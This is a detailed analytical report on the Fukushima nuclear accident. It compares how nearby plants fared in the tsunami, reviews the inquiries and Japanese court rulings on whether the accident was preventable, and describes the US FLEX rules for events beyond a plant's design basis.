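Synolakis and Kânoğlu wonder whether this plant would also have been severely affected if the company had finished the wall late. A flood that stopped all three generators would have caused a station blackout lasting about two days. But the main ground, at 8 metres, and the equipment on it would have stayed dry, so operators could have connected replacement power much more easily than at Daiichi. The wall probably prevented a serious accident, though not necessarily a meltdown.

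### Fukushima Daini

Daini is the most useful comparison because TEPCO ran both plants and used the same method for their tsunami estimates. The estimate for Daini was 5.2 metres in 2002 and, according to the IAEA, 5.0 metres in 2009. TEPCO responded to the 2002 figure by making buildings at Daini watertight. The water in 2011 was 4 metres higher than estimated. It disabled most of the seawater pumps, their switchgear and nine of the 12 generators, leaving only Unit 3 with a working system for removing heat.

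One of the four grid lines was already out of service for maintenance and the earthquake cut two more, but the fourth kept working. With that line and the batteries, operators could read their instruments and control their equipment, while steam-driven pumps kept water in the reactors. Over about 36 hours, workers improvised repairs, replacing damaged motors and laying nearly 9 km of temporary cable to power the electric pumps. Operators prepared to vent the containments in case the repairs failed, but never had to. Unit 3 reached cold shutdown on 12 March, Units 1 and 2 on 14 March and Unit 4 on 15 March.

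The National Research Council judges that the outcome could have been far worse without that grid line. Staff at Daiichi also improvised, but without working instruments or switchgear.

### The generator that survived at Daiichi

Within Daiichi, the air-cooled generator 6B kept supplying Units 5 and 6 because the water did not reach its distribution panel. The other two air-cooled generators, 2B and 4B, failed only because their basement switchboards flooded. *Why Fukushima Was Preventable* (Acton and Hibbs, 2012) attributes the loss of the plant's generators to the destruction of the seawater pumps that cooled them, but this cannot explain the loss of 2B and 4B, which needed no seawater.

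An air-cooled generator in a dry room was therefore useful only if the equipment carrying its power also stayed dry. The higher ground at Units 5 and 6 helped too.

One more dry switchboard might not have saved Units 1 to 3. Units 5 and 6 were already shut down for maintenance, so their fuel gave off less heat and their operators had more time. Unit 1 had been running, and its fuel was probably melting within a few hours of the power failure.

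### How far the comparison holds

Synolakis and Kânoğlu see Onagawa's 2002 analysis as a sign of a superior safety culture at Tohoku Electric. The early committee and the search for Jogan sand support this, since they would be evidence of care even if the plant had not survived. But the company also had an easier problem, because its plant is on the Sanriku coast, where a tsunami had reached 29 metres as recently as 1933. Its engineers did not need geological evidence to know that tsunamis there could be very high. The JSCE method's reliance on recorded earthquakes also did less harm there, because large ones were on record off Sanriku.

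Onagawa's margin was also smaller than its dry site suggests. Sasagawa and Hirata's reconstruction of the tsunami starts with the sea 0.4 metres below mean level, or about 0.3 metres above O.P. In its 2010 study of Daiichi, TEPCO allowed 1.3 metres for high tide. If high tide is similar at Onagawa, the same wave arriving at high tide would have reached about 14 metres, slightly above the lowered ground. A little water on the site would not necessarily have caused an accident.

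Luck also played a part, because wave peaks reinforced each other at Daiichi but not at Daini. If the two wave heights had been swapped, the worse accident might have been at Daini. By a rough comparison, the 13-metre wave would have stood about a metre above Daini's main ground, while the 9-metre wave would have stayed just below Daiichi's lowered main ground. Daiichi would then have lost its seawater pumps but probably kept its batteries and switchgear.

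This weakens any explanation that relies only on some operators being better than others. TEPCO made the same kind of error at both of its plants, but the tsunami exposed it fully at only one. The plants also differ in age, number of reactors and layout, and four plants are too few to show how much each difference contributed. The comparison is better evidence that a plant could lose its seawater pumps and most of its generators and still recover, as long as it kept some power and the water stayed off most of the main ground.

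### Limits exceeded elsewhere

Before 2011, by the IAEA's count, there were three well-documented cases of natural events that exceeded a nuclear plant's design basis.

In December 1999 a storm drove waves up the estuary beside the Blayais plant in France and over its dykes. The water partly flooded two reactor units and entered rooms that held parts of the emergency injection and containment spray systems. It also disabled one of two redundant trains of the service water system, which carries heat away to the estuary. The IAEA and the OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency warned in a report that if a seal protecting the other train had failed in the same way, the plant would have lost its heat sink. The grid failed only briefly, and operators shut the reactors down safely.

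After the Blayais flood, the plant's operator, Électricité de France (EDF), looked for every phenomenon that could flood any of its 19 sites, recalculated the hazard at each and listed the equipment that had to stay dry. It then raised or reinforced dykes, fitted watertight doors and sealed openings. It also prepared for a site losing its grid connection, access roads and communications, as Blayais briefly had. Acton and Hibbs write that European countries strengthened their plants considerably after this flood.

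Five years later the Indian Ocean tsunami reached the Madras plant in southern India without warning. The sea rose almost 5 metres, from its normal level 3 metres below the operating floor of the pump house to about 1.9 metres above it. It flooded seawater pumps but did no damage higher up, and operators shut down the one running reactor. The operator and the regulator recognised that it could have been worse. The plant got an additional diesel generator and diesel-driven fire pumps 2 metres above ground level, a higher location for its uninterruptible power supply, a protective wall and a tsunami warning system.

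On 16 July 2007 an earthquake exceeded the design basis of TEPCO's Kashiwazaki-Kariwa plant. Peak acceleration at the worst-hit reactor was roughly two and a half times the design value. The reactors shut down and cooled normally, although there was a fire and a small release of radioactivity. TEPCO then recalculated the shaking it should expect. At all its plants, it built emergency buildings on seismic isolators, improved firefighting and added connections for injecting water into a reactor with portable pumps. These changes were valuable at Daiichi in 2011.

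On 23 August 2011, five months after the Fukushima accident, a magnitude 5.8 earthquake struck near the North Anna plant in Virginia. The shaking exceeded the plant's design basis for a few seconds, with a peak acceleration about twice the design value. Both reactors shut down and the plant lost grid power, but emergency generators supplied the cooling systems. Inspectors found no significant damage to safety equipment, and the US regulator allowed the reactors to restart that November.

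### What operators learned from other plants

TEPCO reviewed the events at Blayais and Madras and changed little. It decided that the Madras event needed no further evaluation because it was rated Level 0, the lowest on the international scale. The IAEA objects that the rating was based on the event's actual consequences rather than its potential ones. According to guidance for reviewing such events, an event with no consequences may still reveal a serious risk.

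TEPCO's own analysis gives several reasons for its failure. Its probabilistic studies covered only faults inside the plant, and their low risk estimates made staff overconfident. Managers feared that admitting a weakness would lead to a long shutdown or expensive changes. The departments that screened events at foreign plants did not answer to those that ran the reactors, and senior managers took little part.

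The problem went beyond TEPCO. The IAEA found that France, India and Japan each acted thoroughly on their own event and less thoroughly on the others'. It later asked countries to say what they had done about incidents elsewhere, and in 2013 it received 15 replies from six countries to about 80 reports.

### How often such limits fail

This record covers seven plants: Blayais, Madras, Kashiwazaki-Kariwa, Onagawa, Daiichi, Daini and North Anna. A list of only failures cannot show what fraction of limits fail, because it omits the plants where nothing happened. Combined with an independent count of operating experience, it can give a rough minimum frequency of failures.

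Acton and Hibbs count one major release of radioactivity per 7,500 years of reactor operation, based on two releases, which implies about 15,000 reactor-years. If plants have two reactors on average, that is 7,500 plant-years. Suppose each plant has two limits, one for shaking and one for flooding, and each is exceeded on average once in 10,000 years. The expected number of exceedances is then 7,500 × 2 ÷ 10,000, or 1.5.

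The list has seven plants but only five separate events, because one earthquake hit three of the plants. If exceedances occur at random and 1.5 are expected, the chance of five or more is about 2%. Either this was bad luck or many of the limits were weaker than one in 10,000.

The second explanation fits the wide spread that researchers found in the 1990s among earthquake design bases. The weakest limits account for most of the expected exceedances. If a third of limits had a recurrence period of 1,000 years, a third 10,000 and a third 100,000, the average frequency would be about one in 2,700 per year and the expected number of exceedances about 5.5. Those proportions are invented, so the close match with the count of five is partly luck. That count is more likely to be too low than too high, because operators may not have recognised or reported smaller exceedances.

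The list is a much poorer guide to what happens after an event exceeds a plant's design basis. The one meltdown among the seven plants does not imply a one-in-seven chance of meltdown after an exceedance, because the size of the excess and the type of hazard varied widely. Shaking beyond the design basis at Kashiwazaki-Kariwa, North Anna, Onagawa and Daiichi left the main safety systems working. Every flood on the list disabled some safety equipment, even at Madras, where the official rating was zero.

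## Inquiries and court rulings on whether the accident could have been prevented

At least eight bodies investigated the accident between 2012 and 2015, and Japanese courts have heard cases about it ever since. They had most of the same facts and still disagreed about whether anyone could have prevented it. Part of the trouble is that "preventable" combines three claims:

- The people responsible could have foreseen that a tsunami might flood the site.
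- They had a duty to act on what they could have foreseen.
- The action would have kept the fuel from melting.

The accident was preventable in the full sense only if the flood was foreseeable, a foreseeable flood created a duty to act, and the action would have worked. An observer who is 80% sure of each claim should be only about 51% sure that all three are true.

### Foreseeing the flood

Japan's parliament, the Diet, set up the Fukushima Nuclear Accident Independent Investigation Commission (NAIIC), which concluded in July 2012 that the accident was man-made and that TEPCO and its regulators should have foreseen and prevented it. Synolakis and Kânoğlu, drawing on tsunami engineering, likewise argue that the accident would not have happened if TEPCO had followed international practice, let foreign experts review its work and used common sense in reading the geological evidence.

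Acton and Hibbs write only that it is "conceivable" that TEPCO and NISA would have predicted a massive tsunami if they had followed best practice, a weaker claim than their paper's title suggests. They are much more confident that a plant with up-to-date flood protection would have survived one.

TEPCO took the opposite position in its accident report of June 2012, writing that its employees had never imagined such an earthquake and tsunami and "could not possibly have imagined it". This claim has some support, since no Japanese body had forecast a magnitude 9 earthquake off this coast and seismologists were split over HERP's warning about the trench.

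TEPCO and its critics are talking about different events. TEPCO means the 2011 earthquake and tsunami, while its critics mean any flood of the +10 m ground. Such a flood was much easier to foresee, and TEPCO itself had calculated in 2008 that a smaller earthquake could cause one. But the flood it calculated might not have melted any fuel, and one Supreme Court judge later thought that it would not have.

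### The duty to act

Most of the inquiries thought TEPCO should have done more before 2011, but they blamed different things. A private commission argued in February 2012 that Japan had left a national policy to private companies, which could then say they had met the government's standards. The government's investigation committee described TEPCO as a company divided into compartments, where nobody had an overview. The IAEA put much of the blame on a widespread assumption in Japan that such an accident was unthinkable, which neither the operators nor the regulators challenged.

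The National Research Council found TEPCO's lack of urgency puzzling, because the company had improved its plants quickly after the 2007 earthquake at Kashiwazaki-Kariwa but only asked for more studies after the 2008 tsunami calculations. The council's Finding 3.1, which it called the overarching lesson of the accident, is that operators and regulators must actively seek out new scientific information about hazards, include it in their risk assessments, and take timely countermeasures when it substantially changes the risk. The council added that judging TEPCO's preparations was not its task, so the finding is a rule for American plants.

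TEPCO has changed its position more than once. *TEPCO and its governance*, Okuyama's chapter in a ten-year follow-up inquiry, traces one change to Takafumi Anegawa, a TEPCO engineer who thought that the company could never run a nuclear plant again if its remorse went no further than the 2012 report. He began writing a supplement on his own initiative. The corporate affairs and planning departments fought it, because admitting that the disaster was partly man-made could hurt former managers in court. By then the government owned most of TEPCO's capital, and in March 2013 the company published the supplement as its official reform plan. But in court filings in 2017 and 2019, TEPCO still called its pre-accident tsunami precautions appropriate and reasonable.

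The reform plan was written to win back trust, and the filings were written to avoid liability, so neither is neutral evidence. The testimony of TEPCO's engineers is more useful. Prosecutors questioned them in 2012 and 2013, but the public only learned what they had said from the trials of 2017 to 2019. According to Okuyama, none of the earlier reports include these details.

The engineers of the Civil Engineering Survey Group had decided around December 2007 to adopt HERP's view and expected to build protection. Makoto Takao, one of the group's managers, testified that he lost heart when Muto referred the matter to the JSCE on 31 July 2008. His subordinate Toshimichi Kaneto was fairly sure that the JSCE would also conclude that the tsunami HERP had warned of could occur, because he knew of no technical grounds for overturning the warning. Toshiaki Sakai, who led the group, saw the referral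 as "buying time".

The managers who disagreed were not tsunami specialists. Kazuhiko Yamashita, their department's second in command, told prosecutors that he found the 15.7-metre figure unrealistic but had no particular scientific grounds for rejecting it. Yoshida called himself almost an amateur on the subject.

This weakens TEPCO's explanation that its staff considered the calculated heights unrealistic, since the engineers who had done the work took them seriously. They were speaking years later and had an interest in having been right, but internal documents and emails from the time support them. Still, the engineers did not treat the danger as immediate. Kaneto said he had believed TEPCO would build something eventually, even if "it might be delayed a little".

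### The criminal trial

The only criminal case began with a complaint from more than 5,700 Fukushima residents. Public prosecutors declined to bring charges, but a citizens' review panel overruled them. In February 2016, lawyers acting as prosecutors indicted three former executives for professional negligence resulting in death and injury. They were former chairman Tsunehisa Katsumata and former vice presidents Sakae Muto and Ichiro Takekuro. World Nuclear News' *Court clears three former Tepco executives* puts the deaths at 44, mainly of sick and elderly people who had to evacuate.

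The Tokyo District Court acquitted all three executives on 19 September 2019, ruling that they could not have foreseen the massive earthquake and tsunami. The judges also reasoned that, by the time the executives learned of the danger, only shutting down the plant would certainly have prevented the accident, and that the evidence was too weak to require a shutdown. The Tokyo High Court upheld the acquittals in January 2023.

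The Supreme Court announced on 6 March 2025 that it had rejected the final appeal. Newsday reported that the judges agreed a tsunami as large as the one that hit the plant was unforeseeable. Katsumata had died in 2024, which ended the case against him. According to The Japan Times (2025), the acquittals of Muto and Takekuro became final on 11 March 2025, the 14th anniversary of the accident, when the lawyers acting as prosecutors filed no objection.

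### The Supreme Court on the state's liability

Residents who sued TEPCO for damages did not have to prove negligence, because Japanese law makes a nuclear operator pay for nuclear damage whether or not it was at fault. The harder question was whether the state also had to pay for failing to make TEPCO act. By June 2022, according to Nuclear Engineering International, more than 12,000 people had joined about 30 such suits, and lower courts had ruled in 23. In 12 they found both the state and TEPCO negligent, and in the other 11 they ordered only TEPCO to pay.

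On 17 June 2022 the Supreme Court decided four of these cases together, ruling three to one for the state. The official translation of one judgment, the Supreme Court of Japan's *2021(Ju)342* (2022), gives the reasoning of both sides.

In that case the Sendai High Court had ruled for the residents in September 2020. It found that by the end of 2002 the minister in charge of nuclear safety could have foreseen a tsunami above the +10 m ground by having TEPCO run a calculation based on HERP's evaluation, and should therefore have issued an order by the end of 2006. The court presumed that an order would have prevented the accident, because the residents had named specific protective measures and the state had not shown that the accident would have happened despite them.

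The Supreme Court majority did not decide whether the tsunami was foreseeable or whether the minister had a duty to act. It went straight to the question of whether an order would have worked:

1. Before 2011, Japanese plants protected themselves from tsunamis by keeping the sea off the site. An operator who expected flooding would build a seawall or breakwater.
2. If the minister had ordered TEPCO to act on HERP's evaluation, TEPCO would very probably have built a wall for the tsunami it calculated in 2008. The majority considered that calculation reasonable and already on the safe side.
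3. Nothing known before the accident suggested that such a wall would be insufficient, so TEPCO would probably have done nothing more.
4. The real tsunami was much larger. Water near the main buildings was up to 5.5 metres deep, against 2.6 metres in the calculation, and it came over the eastern shore as well as from the south-east.
5. A wall built for the calculated tsunami would mainly have protected the south-eastern side. A large amount of water would probably still have entered, and a similar accident could well have followed.

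Most of this is plausible, but the third step is doubtful. It infers what TEPCO would have done from what the industry normally did, so the lower the industry's standard, the harder it is to hold the regulator liable for tolerating that standard.

In his dissent, Justice Mamoru Miura argued that the law required protection against even extremely rare disasters, and that beliefs formed through years of neglect could not determine what was necessary. He also denied that relying on a seawall was established practice for a site expected to flood. Japanese plants had relied on high ground, and as far as he could tell, no reactor had received a licence on the assumption that a wall would keep its site dry. HERP's evaluation had therefore put TEPCO in an unprecedented situation.

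Miura thought that the minister could have recognised the danger by about July 2003. A wall would have taken years to build, so TEPCO would meanwhile have had to make the rooms with emergency power equipment watertight. It would have kept that protection after finishing the wall, because one flood could disable all the emergency power at once. He expected any wall to cover the eastern shore too, because the 2008 calculation put the water within about a metre of ground level there, which is too small a margin to rely on in a tsunami calculation.

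Miura also disagreed with the usual account of the regulator's powers. The state told the court that the minister could not order changes to the basic design of a licensed plant, and the IAEA similarly reports that NISA had no such authority. Miura read the Electricity Business Act as letting the minister order an operator to bring a plant up to the technical standards, which required protection wherever a tsunami was likely to cause damage. The majority did not settle this question.

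His dissent describes an exchange from August 2002, the month after HERP published its evaluation. NISA asked TEPCO about the evaluation, and TEPCO answered that no tsunami earthquake was on record off Fukushima. NISA told the company to find out the basis for HERP's view. TEPCO consulted a member of the HERP subcommittee, who had personally objected to the conclusion but confirmed that the subcommittee had reached it. The company then told NISA that it would deal with the matter probabilistically. NISA had asked the right question almost nine years before the accident, but it accepted this answer, which led to no change at the plant.

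Justice Koichi Kusano, who voted with the majority, considered an argument more favorable to the residents. He thought it might be fair to hold the state liable if even an earthquake of the size HERP warned of would have melted fuel with no precautions in place.

He assessed each unit and concluded that the plant would probably have survived. An earthquake of this kind shakes the ground only mildly, so grid power would have stayed on. The calculated water depth was less than a metre around Unit 1 and about a metre around Unit 2. Unit 3's own switchyard would have been under more than 3.5 metres of water, but the unit was drawing its power through Unit 2 that day because of construction work. Unit 4 would have lost all power, but its fuel was in the storage pool. In the real accident, that fuel stayed covered for more than eight days with no water added.

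Kusano inferred that the state's inaction made no difference, because precautions would have failed against the real tsunami and the plant would have survived the predicted one without them. He admitted that he was "filled with horror" at how much depended on chance, such as the wiring of Unit 3 that day, and wrote that this dependence could be a strong ground for finding that the state had breached its duty.

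His analysis is a reason not to assume that any water on the +10 m ground would have caused a meltdown, but it covers only two tsunamis. A regulator in 2003 had to protect the plant against a range of tsunamis, including some large enough to flood the switchgear but small enough for a wall to stop.

### The shareholders' award and its reversal

Less than a month after that ruling, another court ruled on a lawsuit that shareholders had filed in March 2012 on TEPCO's behalf, which meant any damages would go to the company and not to them. On 13 July 2022 the Tokyo District Court ordered four of the five defendants, Katsumata and three other former TEPCO executives, to pay 13.32 trillion yen, about $97 billion at the time. According to *Japan court holds utility execs liable for Fukushima crisis* (Yamaguchi, 2022), the judges found that the four knew the risk of a serious accident in a major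 tsunami and failed in their duty to take the utmost precautions.

The sum is based on the cost of the accident, not on what the four could pay. *News Watch*, a newsletter of the anti-nuclear Citizens' Nuclear Information Center, breaks it down into 1.615 trillion yen for decommissioning, 4.6226 trillion for decontamination and other measures, and the rest for compensation to victims. The newsletter prints the compensation figure as 7.834 trillion, but it must be 7.083 trillion for the parts to match the total.

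The court also accepted that making the main buildings and the rooms with important equipment watertight could have prevented the disaster. The Supreme Court majority had just concluded that a government order would probably not have led TEPCO to do this. The two decisions are legally compatible, because the directors' case concerned what they should have done without an order. But readers could get opposite impressions from them of whether watertight doors were a realistic option before 2011.

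The Tokyo High Court overturned the award on 6 June 2025. It found that the tsunami was not foreseeable (JURIST, *Japan high court overturns Fukushima disaster compensation ruling*, 2025). The judges did not consider the long-term predictions "pressing data" that required immediate measures (MarketBeat, *Japanese court rejects damage claims against utility executives over Fukushima disaster*, 2025). The plaintiffs said they would appeal to the Supreme Court.

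| Date | Court | Case | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 September 2019 | Tokyo District Court | Criminal | Three executives acquitted |
| 30 September 2020 | Sendai High Court | Residents against the state | State liable |
| 17 June 2022 | Supreme Court | Residents against the state | State not liable |
| 13 July 2022 | Tokyo District Court | Shareholders against executives | Four executives to pay 13.32 trillion yen |
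| January 2023 | Tokyo High Court | Criminal | Acquittals upheld |
| March 2025 | Supreme Court | Criminal | Acquittals of the two surviving executives final |
| 6 June 2025 | Tokyo High Court | Shareholders against executives | Award overturned |

### Walls, doors and generators

Whether a wall would have been ready in time depends on when work should have begun. TEPCO's engineers estimated in 2008 that an offshore breakwater would take about four years.

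| When work could have started | Time until the tsunami | Four-year breakwater ready? |
|---|---|---|
| July 2003, when Miura thought that the danger was recognisable | 7 years 8 months | Yes |
| End of 2006, the Sendai High Court's deadline for an order | 4 years 2 months | Barely |
| 31 July 2008, when TEPCO's managers discussed the breakwater | 2 years 7 months | No |

The plant would therefore not have had a finished breakwater by the time of the tsunami even if the managers had decided differently in July 2008. Even a finished one might have failed. According to Synolakis and Kânoğlu, the breakwater at Kamaishi, north of Onagawa, was the largest and deepest in the world, took more than three decades to build and cost nearly $1.5 billion, but it largely crumpled in the 2011 tsunami.

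Quicker and cheaper measures could have been in place by 2011 even if TEPCO had not started until 2008. Acton and Hibbs recommend moving generators and batteries uphill or into watertight bunkers, waterproofing their connections to the safety systems, and protecting the seawater pumps or adding another way to remove heat. The National Research Council lists similar steps, including sealing the entrances to buildings and keeping extra backup equipment higher on the site. It warns that these steps might not have been enough against the 2011 tsunami, but thinks they might have reduced the damage and given operators more time.

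TEPCO's account of its 2008 meetings includes none of this, and Okuyama offers an explanation. The engineers who studied the tsunami were civil engineers, who knew how to design walls and breakwaters but not reactor equipment. In 2009 they proposed a team from several departments, but the company did not accept the proposal. When Sakai raised the subject with the manager responsible for the earthquake safety of equipment, the manager asked whether he could really go to busy manufacturers without a definite tsunami height. Sakai had to agree, since his group could not settle on a height while the JSCE was studying it. The decision to wait for a better design height therefore also stopped work on measures that did not need an exact one.

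The judges disagreed about whether anyone before 2011 would have thought of such measures. Justice Hiroyuki Kanno, who also voted with the majority, wrote that no expert seemed to have seriously argued for adding other protection to a seawall, and he saw no expert knowledge that watertight doors were a reliable defence against tsunamis. This is hard to accept as a statement about the engineering, because EDF had fitted watertight doors after the Blayais flood and TEPCO itself had made parts of buildings at Fukushima Daini watertight. After the 1993 tsunami overtopped the 4.5-metre seawall on Okushiri, the Japanese tsunami researchers Shuto and Fujima wrote that this called for "serious reflection" on relying mainly on structures. They were writing about protecting towns, though, and no Japanese rule required a nuclear plant to combine a wall with watertight rooms.

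Miura thought the doors would have held, because the tsunami had not significantly damaged the outer walls and pillars, and even the existing entrances, which were not built to resist water, had kept some of it out. The evidence from Daini gives this view less support, because nine of its 12 generators stopped working despite waterproofing based on a tsunami estimate of 5.2 metres.

The force on a door shows why the design depth matters. Still water pushes on a submerged door with a force equal to the density of seawater × gravity × the door's area × the depth at its midpoint. For a door 1 metre wide and 2 metres high, with its sill at ground level, this force is equivalent to a weight of about 3.3 tonnes in water 2.6 metres deep, the depth calculated beside Unit 4's reactor building. In 5.5 metres, the greatest depth near the main buildings in 2011, it is about 9.2 tonnes, or 2.8 times as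 much. Moving water and debris would add to both. A door built for the calculated depth at that spot would have needed a very large margin to survive.

But TEPCO's 2008 calculation seems to have predicted nearly 5 metres of water beside the shared building that housed two of the air-cooled generators. A door built for 5 metres would have borne only about an eighth more than its design load in 5.5 metres of still water. Protecting that building, including its basement switchboards, to the depth TEPCO had calculated would probably have saved both generators.

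Two running generators would not have been enough on their own, because most of the switchgear in the turbine buildings was under water. Some survived, including four low-voltage panels at Unit 2 that could have received power. Dry batteries would have mattered more in the first hours, because with them operators at Unit 1 could have read their instruments and reopened the isolation condenser.

The most convincing counterfactual is therefore one in which the batteries, a route for power and at least one generator stayed dry. The plant would then probably have had working instruments and enough time for improvised repairs, as Daini did.

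### Why courts and inquiries reach different answers

A criminal court must acquit if it has a reasonable doubt about any part of the charge, and a Japanese civil court still expects a high probability that the defendant's failure caused the harm. An inquiry has no such threshold and can recommend a measure because it would probably have helped.

This matters most when the question is whether a measure would have worked. Suppose watertight rooms would have cut the chance of a meltdown in the 2011 flood from nearly 100% to 60%. An engineer would be right to want them, since they would have prevented about four in ten such accidents. A court asking whether the accident would have happened anyway would have to answer, also correctly, that it probably would, and find no liability.

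Inquiries and courts also use hindsight differently. The National Research Council was looking for improvements to American plants, so it could use everything learned from the accident. A court has to judge people by what they could have known. Kanno compared the case to a medical accident that a later inquiry finds could have been avoided with equipment that no hospital had at the time. The comparison is fair to a single doctor or a small hospital, but it suits a regulator less well, because setting the standard for every plant was part of the regulator's job.

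Criminal law also looks for fault in particular people, while the inquiries mostly described faults in organisations. A company like TEPCO can have all the information it needs to prevent an accident without any director knowing enough to be guilty of a crime. Okuyama reports that TEPCO's tsunami engineers seem to have had only two chances to discuss the danger with Muto. Sakai encouraged his staff to take up smoking so that they could talk to senior colleagues in the smoking room. When Takao told other engineers in March 2008 that the tsunami could be 12 to 13 metres high, Sakai reminded him to brief the manager earlier next time.

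The evidence also differed. The 2012 inquiries did not describe the testimony that the trials later made public, and the judges in the residents' suits had to rule on the measures the residents' lawyers had proposed and proved.

The sums at stake may also have influenced the judges, although they do not say so. In *Focusing on ESG Could Prevent Disasters Like Fukushima*, Hamabe asks how much liability directors should bear for extremely unlikely but extremely damaging accidents. Four people could never have paid an award of 13 trillion yen, so its main effect would have been to warn other directors.

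Kanno wrote that the state had promoted nuclear power as national policy and should therefore carry the largest share of relief for victims, regardless of negligence. By his account, it had already given TEPCO about 10 trillion yen in financial assistance through a special corporation, which allowed the company to pay victims. He also found that both TEPCO and the state had acted far too slowly in the nine years after HERP's evaluation.

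## FLEX and the American rules for events beyond the design basis

Courts and inquiries in Japan asked whether TEPCO should have foreseen a flood at its plant. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American reactors, was responsible for about 65 sites and could not know which of their design limits were too low. Its main response was to require every plant to prepare for the loss of power and cooling, whatever the cause. The industry meets this requirement with a strategy called FLEX, which relies on portable pumps, generators and prepared connections.

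Protection built to a design basis depends on choosing the right event. FLEX planners instead assume that the plant has lost its grid connection, its emergency generators and its normal access to the river, lake or sea that takes away its heat, and they work out how to keep the fuel covered with water. They do not have to know whether a tsunami, a burst dam or something nobody has thought of caused the loss, because in every case overheated fuel needs only water, a way for the steam to escape, and enough electricity to read the instruments and work the valves.

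### From September 2001 to March 2012

American rules had covered some events outside the design basis since the 1980s. The NRC added requirements for station blackout and for reactors that fail to shut down when they should, after operating experience and risk studies showed that these events mattered. The NRC did not require equipment of the same quality or calculations as cautious as those for design-basis events.

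The attacks of 11 September 2001 led to a broader requirement. In February 2002 the NRC ordered operators to prepare ways of cooling the fuel after an explosion or fire had destroyed a large area of the plant. Engineers call these the B.5.b measures, after a paragraph in the order. Plants bought portable pumps and wrote procedures for running steam-driven pumps by hand without electricity. The NRC turned the measures into a permanent rule in 2009.

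The Japanese parliament's commission found that NISA knew about the B.5.b measures but did not pass them on to Japanese operators. It wrote that the accident might have been preventable if TEPCO had adopted them. This is plausible for Unit 1, where operators needed to reopen the isolation condenser without power. It is less certain for the whole site, because the American measures were designed for damage to one reactor, and plants did not have to protect the portable equipment from floods or earthquakes.

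A team of senior NRC staff, the Near-Term Task Force, reviewed American rules after the accident and reported on 12 July 2011. According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (2019), in the notice of its final rule on the subject, the task force saw no imminent risk from American plants but made 12 recommendations. It thought explicit requirements for events beyond the design basis would strengthen defence in depth. For station blackout, it proposed that plants be able to cope for eight hours with installed equipment and for 72 hours with additional equipment and procedures, while help came from off site.

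The NRC went further than 72 hours. On 12 March 2012 it issued Order EA-12-049, which required every plant to be able to cool its reactor cores and spent fuel pools and maintain containment indefinitely without its installed alternating-current power, even if all reactors on the site were affected at once. A second order required reliable water-level gauges in the pools. Such gauges would have shown the operators at Daiichi that their fear about Unit 4's pool was mistaken. A third order dealt with venting the containments of reactors similar to those at Daiichi.

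The agency could act this quickly because it used orders, which change licences directly. A general rule takes years of drafts and public comment, and the one for events beyond the design basis took until 2019.

### The three phases

The Nuclear Energy Institute, the American industry's trade body, published a guide to meeting the order, NEI 12-06, in August 2012, and the NRC accepted it with some clarifications. It follows the order in dividing the response into three phases:

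1. Operators use what is already installed, mainly batteries, steam-driven pumps and tanks of water.
2. Crews bring out portable pumps and generators from stores on the site and plug them into prepared connections. A site must have one set for each reactor and one spare set, which the guide calls N+1.
3. Larger equipment arrives from one of two regional centres, in Memphis, Tennessee, and Phoenix, Arizona. Each centre keeps five sets, four of them ready to go, and plans to deliver within 24 hours of a request.

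The connections are as important as the pumps. TEPCO's crews had fire engines in March 2011, but they could not push water into a reactor until its pressure had fallen, and some of the water ran off into side pipes. American utilities fitted standard couplings at their plants, usually with a second connection elsewhere in case debris blocked the first, and wrote instructions for lowering the pressure in time.

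The guide also has planners assume that installed equipment able to withstand the plant's design-basis hazards stays available, which normally includes the batteries and the switchboards they feed. At Daiichi the flood disabled the batteries of three units within minutes. American plants have procedures for reading key instruments with portable meters if the batteries fail, but their main timelines do not start with the batteries lost. FLEX therefore assumes a loss of power from any cause, but it still uses the old design basis to decide which equipment survives.

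### How much water and how much time

Engineers often estimate the fuel's decay heat after shutdown with an approximate formula:

*P* / *P*₀ = 0.066 × [*t*^(−0.2) − (*t* + *T*)^(−0.2)]

Here *P*₀ is the reactor's full thermal power, *t* is the time since shutdown and *T* is how long the reactor ran beforehand, both in seconds. For a reactor of 3,000 MW that has run for two years, the formula gives about 15 MW one day after shutdown, or 0.5% of full power.

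Fifteen megawatts of heat is 54,000 megajoules an hour. Heating a kilogram of water from 20 °C and boiling it away takes about 2.6 megajoules, so the reactor boils off about 21 tonnes of water an hour, or roughly 350 litres a minute. An ordinary fire engine can pump ten times as much. Pumping 350 litres a minute into a vessel at 20 times atmospheric pressure takes only about 12 kilowatts, plus losses in the pump. A pump with a small engine can therefore supply enough water to remove 15 megawatts of heat, as long as someone has connected it and it has water to pump.

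The timeline below follows a hypothetical plant through a blackout. The plant has a pressurised-water reactor, the most common type in the United States, in which a closed loop of water carries heat from the fuel to steam generators, where it boils a separate supply of water. It has a 500-tonne tank for this second supply and batteries that last eight hours if operators switch off everything they can spare. The times are typical of American plans, and the heat and water figures come from the formula.

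| Time since shutdown | Decay heat | Water boiled so far | What the crew is doing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | | 0 | A steam-driven pump starts and feeds the steam generators from the tank |
| 1 hour | 33 MW | 60 tonnes | Operators conclude that power will not return soon and begin to switch off battery loads |
| 4 hours | 24 MW | 170 tonnes | Operators lower the steam pressure; crews clear debris and tow out the portable equipment |
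| 8 hours | 20 MW | 290 tonnes | A portable generator must be running to recharge the batteries |
| 16 hours | 17 MW | 490 tonnes | The tank is nearly empty; a portable pump must refill it from a river, lake or pond |
| 24 hours | 15 MW | 670 tonnes | The first equipment arrives from a regional centre |
| 72 hours | 11 MW | 1,500 tonnes | Larger pumps and generators take over |

A real plant would need somewhat more water, because the crew also has to cool the reactor's own hot metal and water. The seals on the main coolant pumps leak if they aren't cooled, so operators must add water to the closed loop as well. Many plants have fitted new seals that leak much less.

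The deadlines at eight and 16 hours both come before the regional equipment arrives. A plant that loses its on-site portable equipment therefore cannot count on replacements from Memphis or Phoenix arriving in time. The invented plant can carry out the second phase only if its store protects the equipment.

### Re-evaluating every site's hazards

On the day it issued the orders, the NRC also wrote to every operator asking for new calculations of the flood and earthquake hazards at its sites. It did so under a regulation that lets it demand information for deciding whether to change a licence. Operators first had to walk through each plant and check that the protection described in the licence existed and worked.

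A flood on the Missouri River had just shown why such checks were necessary. In 2010 NRC inspectors found that the Fort Calhoun plant in Nebraska was not protected up to its licensed flood level, and the operator had to improve its defences. From June 2011 the river surrounded the plant for weeks. The water stayed below the design level, and the reactor was already shut down for refuelling.

Operators had to do the new calculations with the methods and data that the NRC would expect for a new reactor. The earthquake studies were probabilistic. The flood studies were mostly deterministic and treated each source of flooding separately, including heavy rain on the site, rivers, failed dams, storm surges and tsunamis. Operators then compared the results with the design basis.

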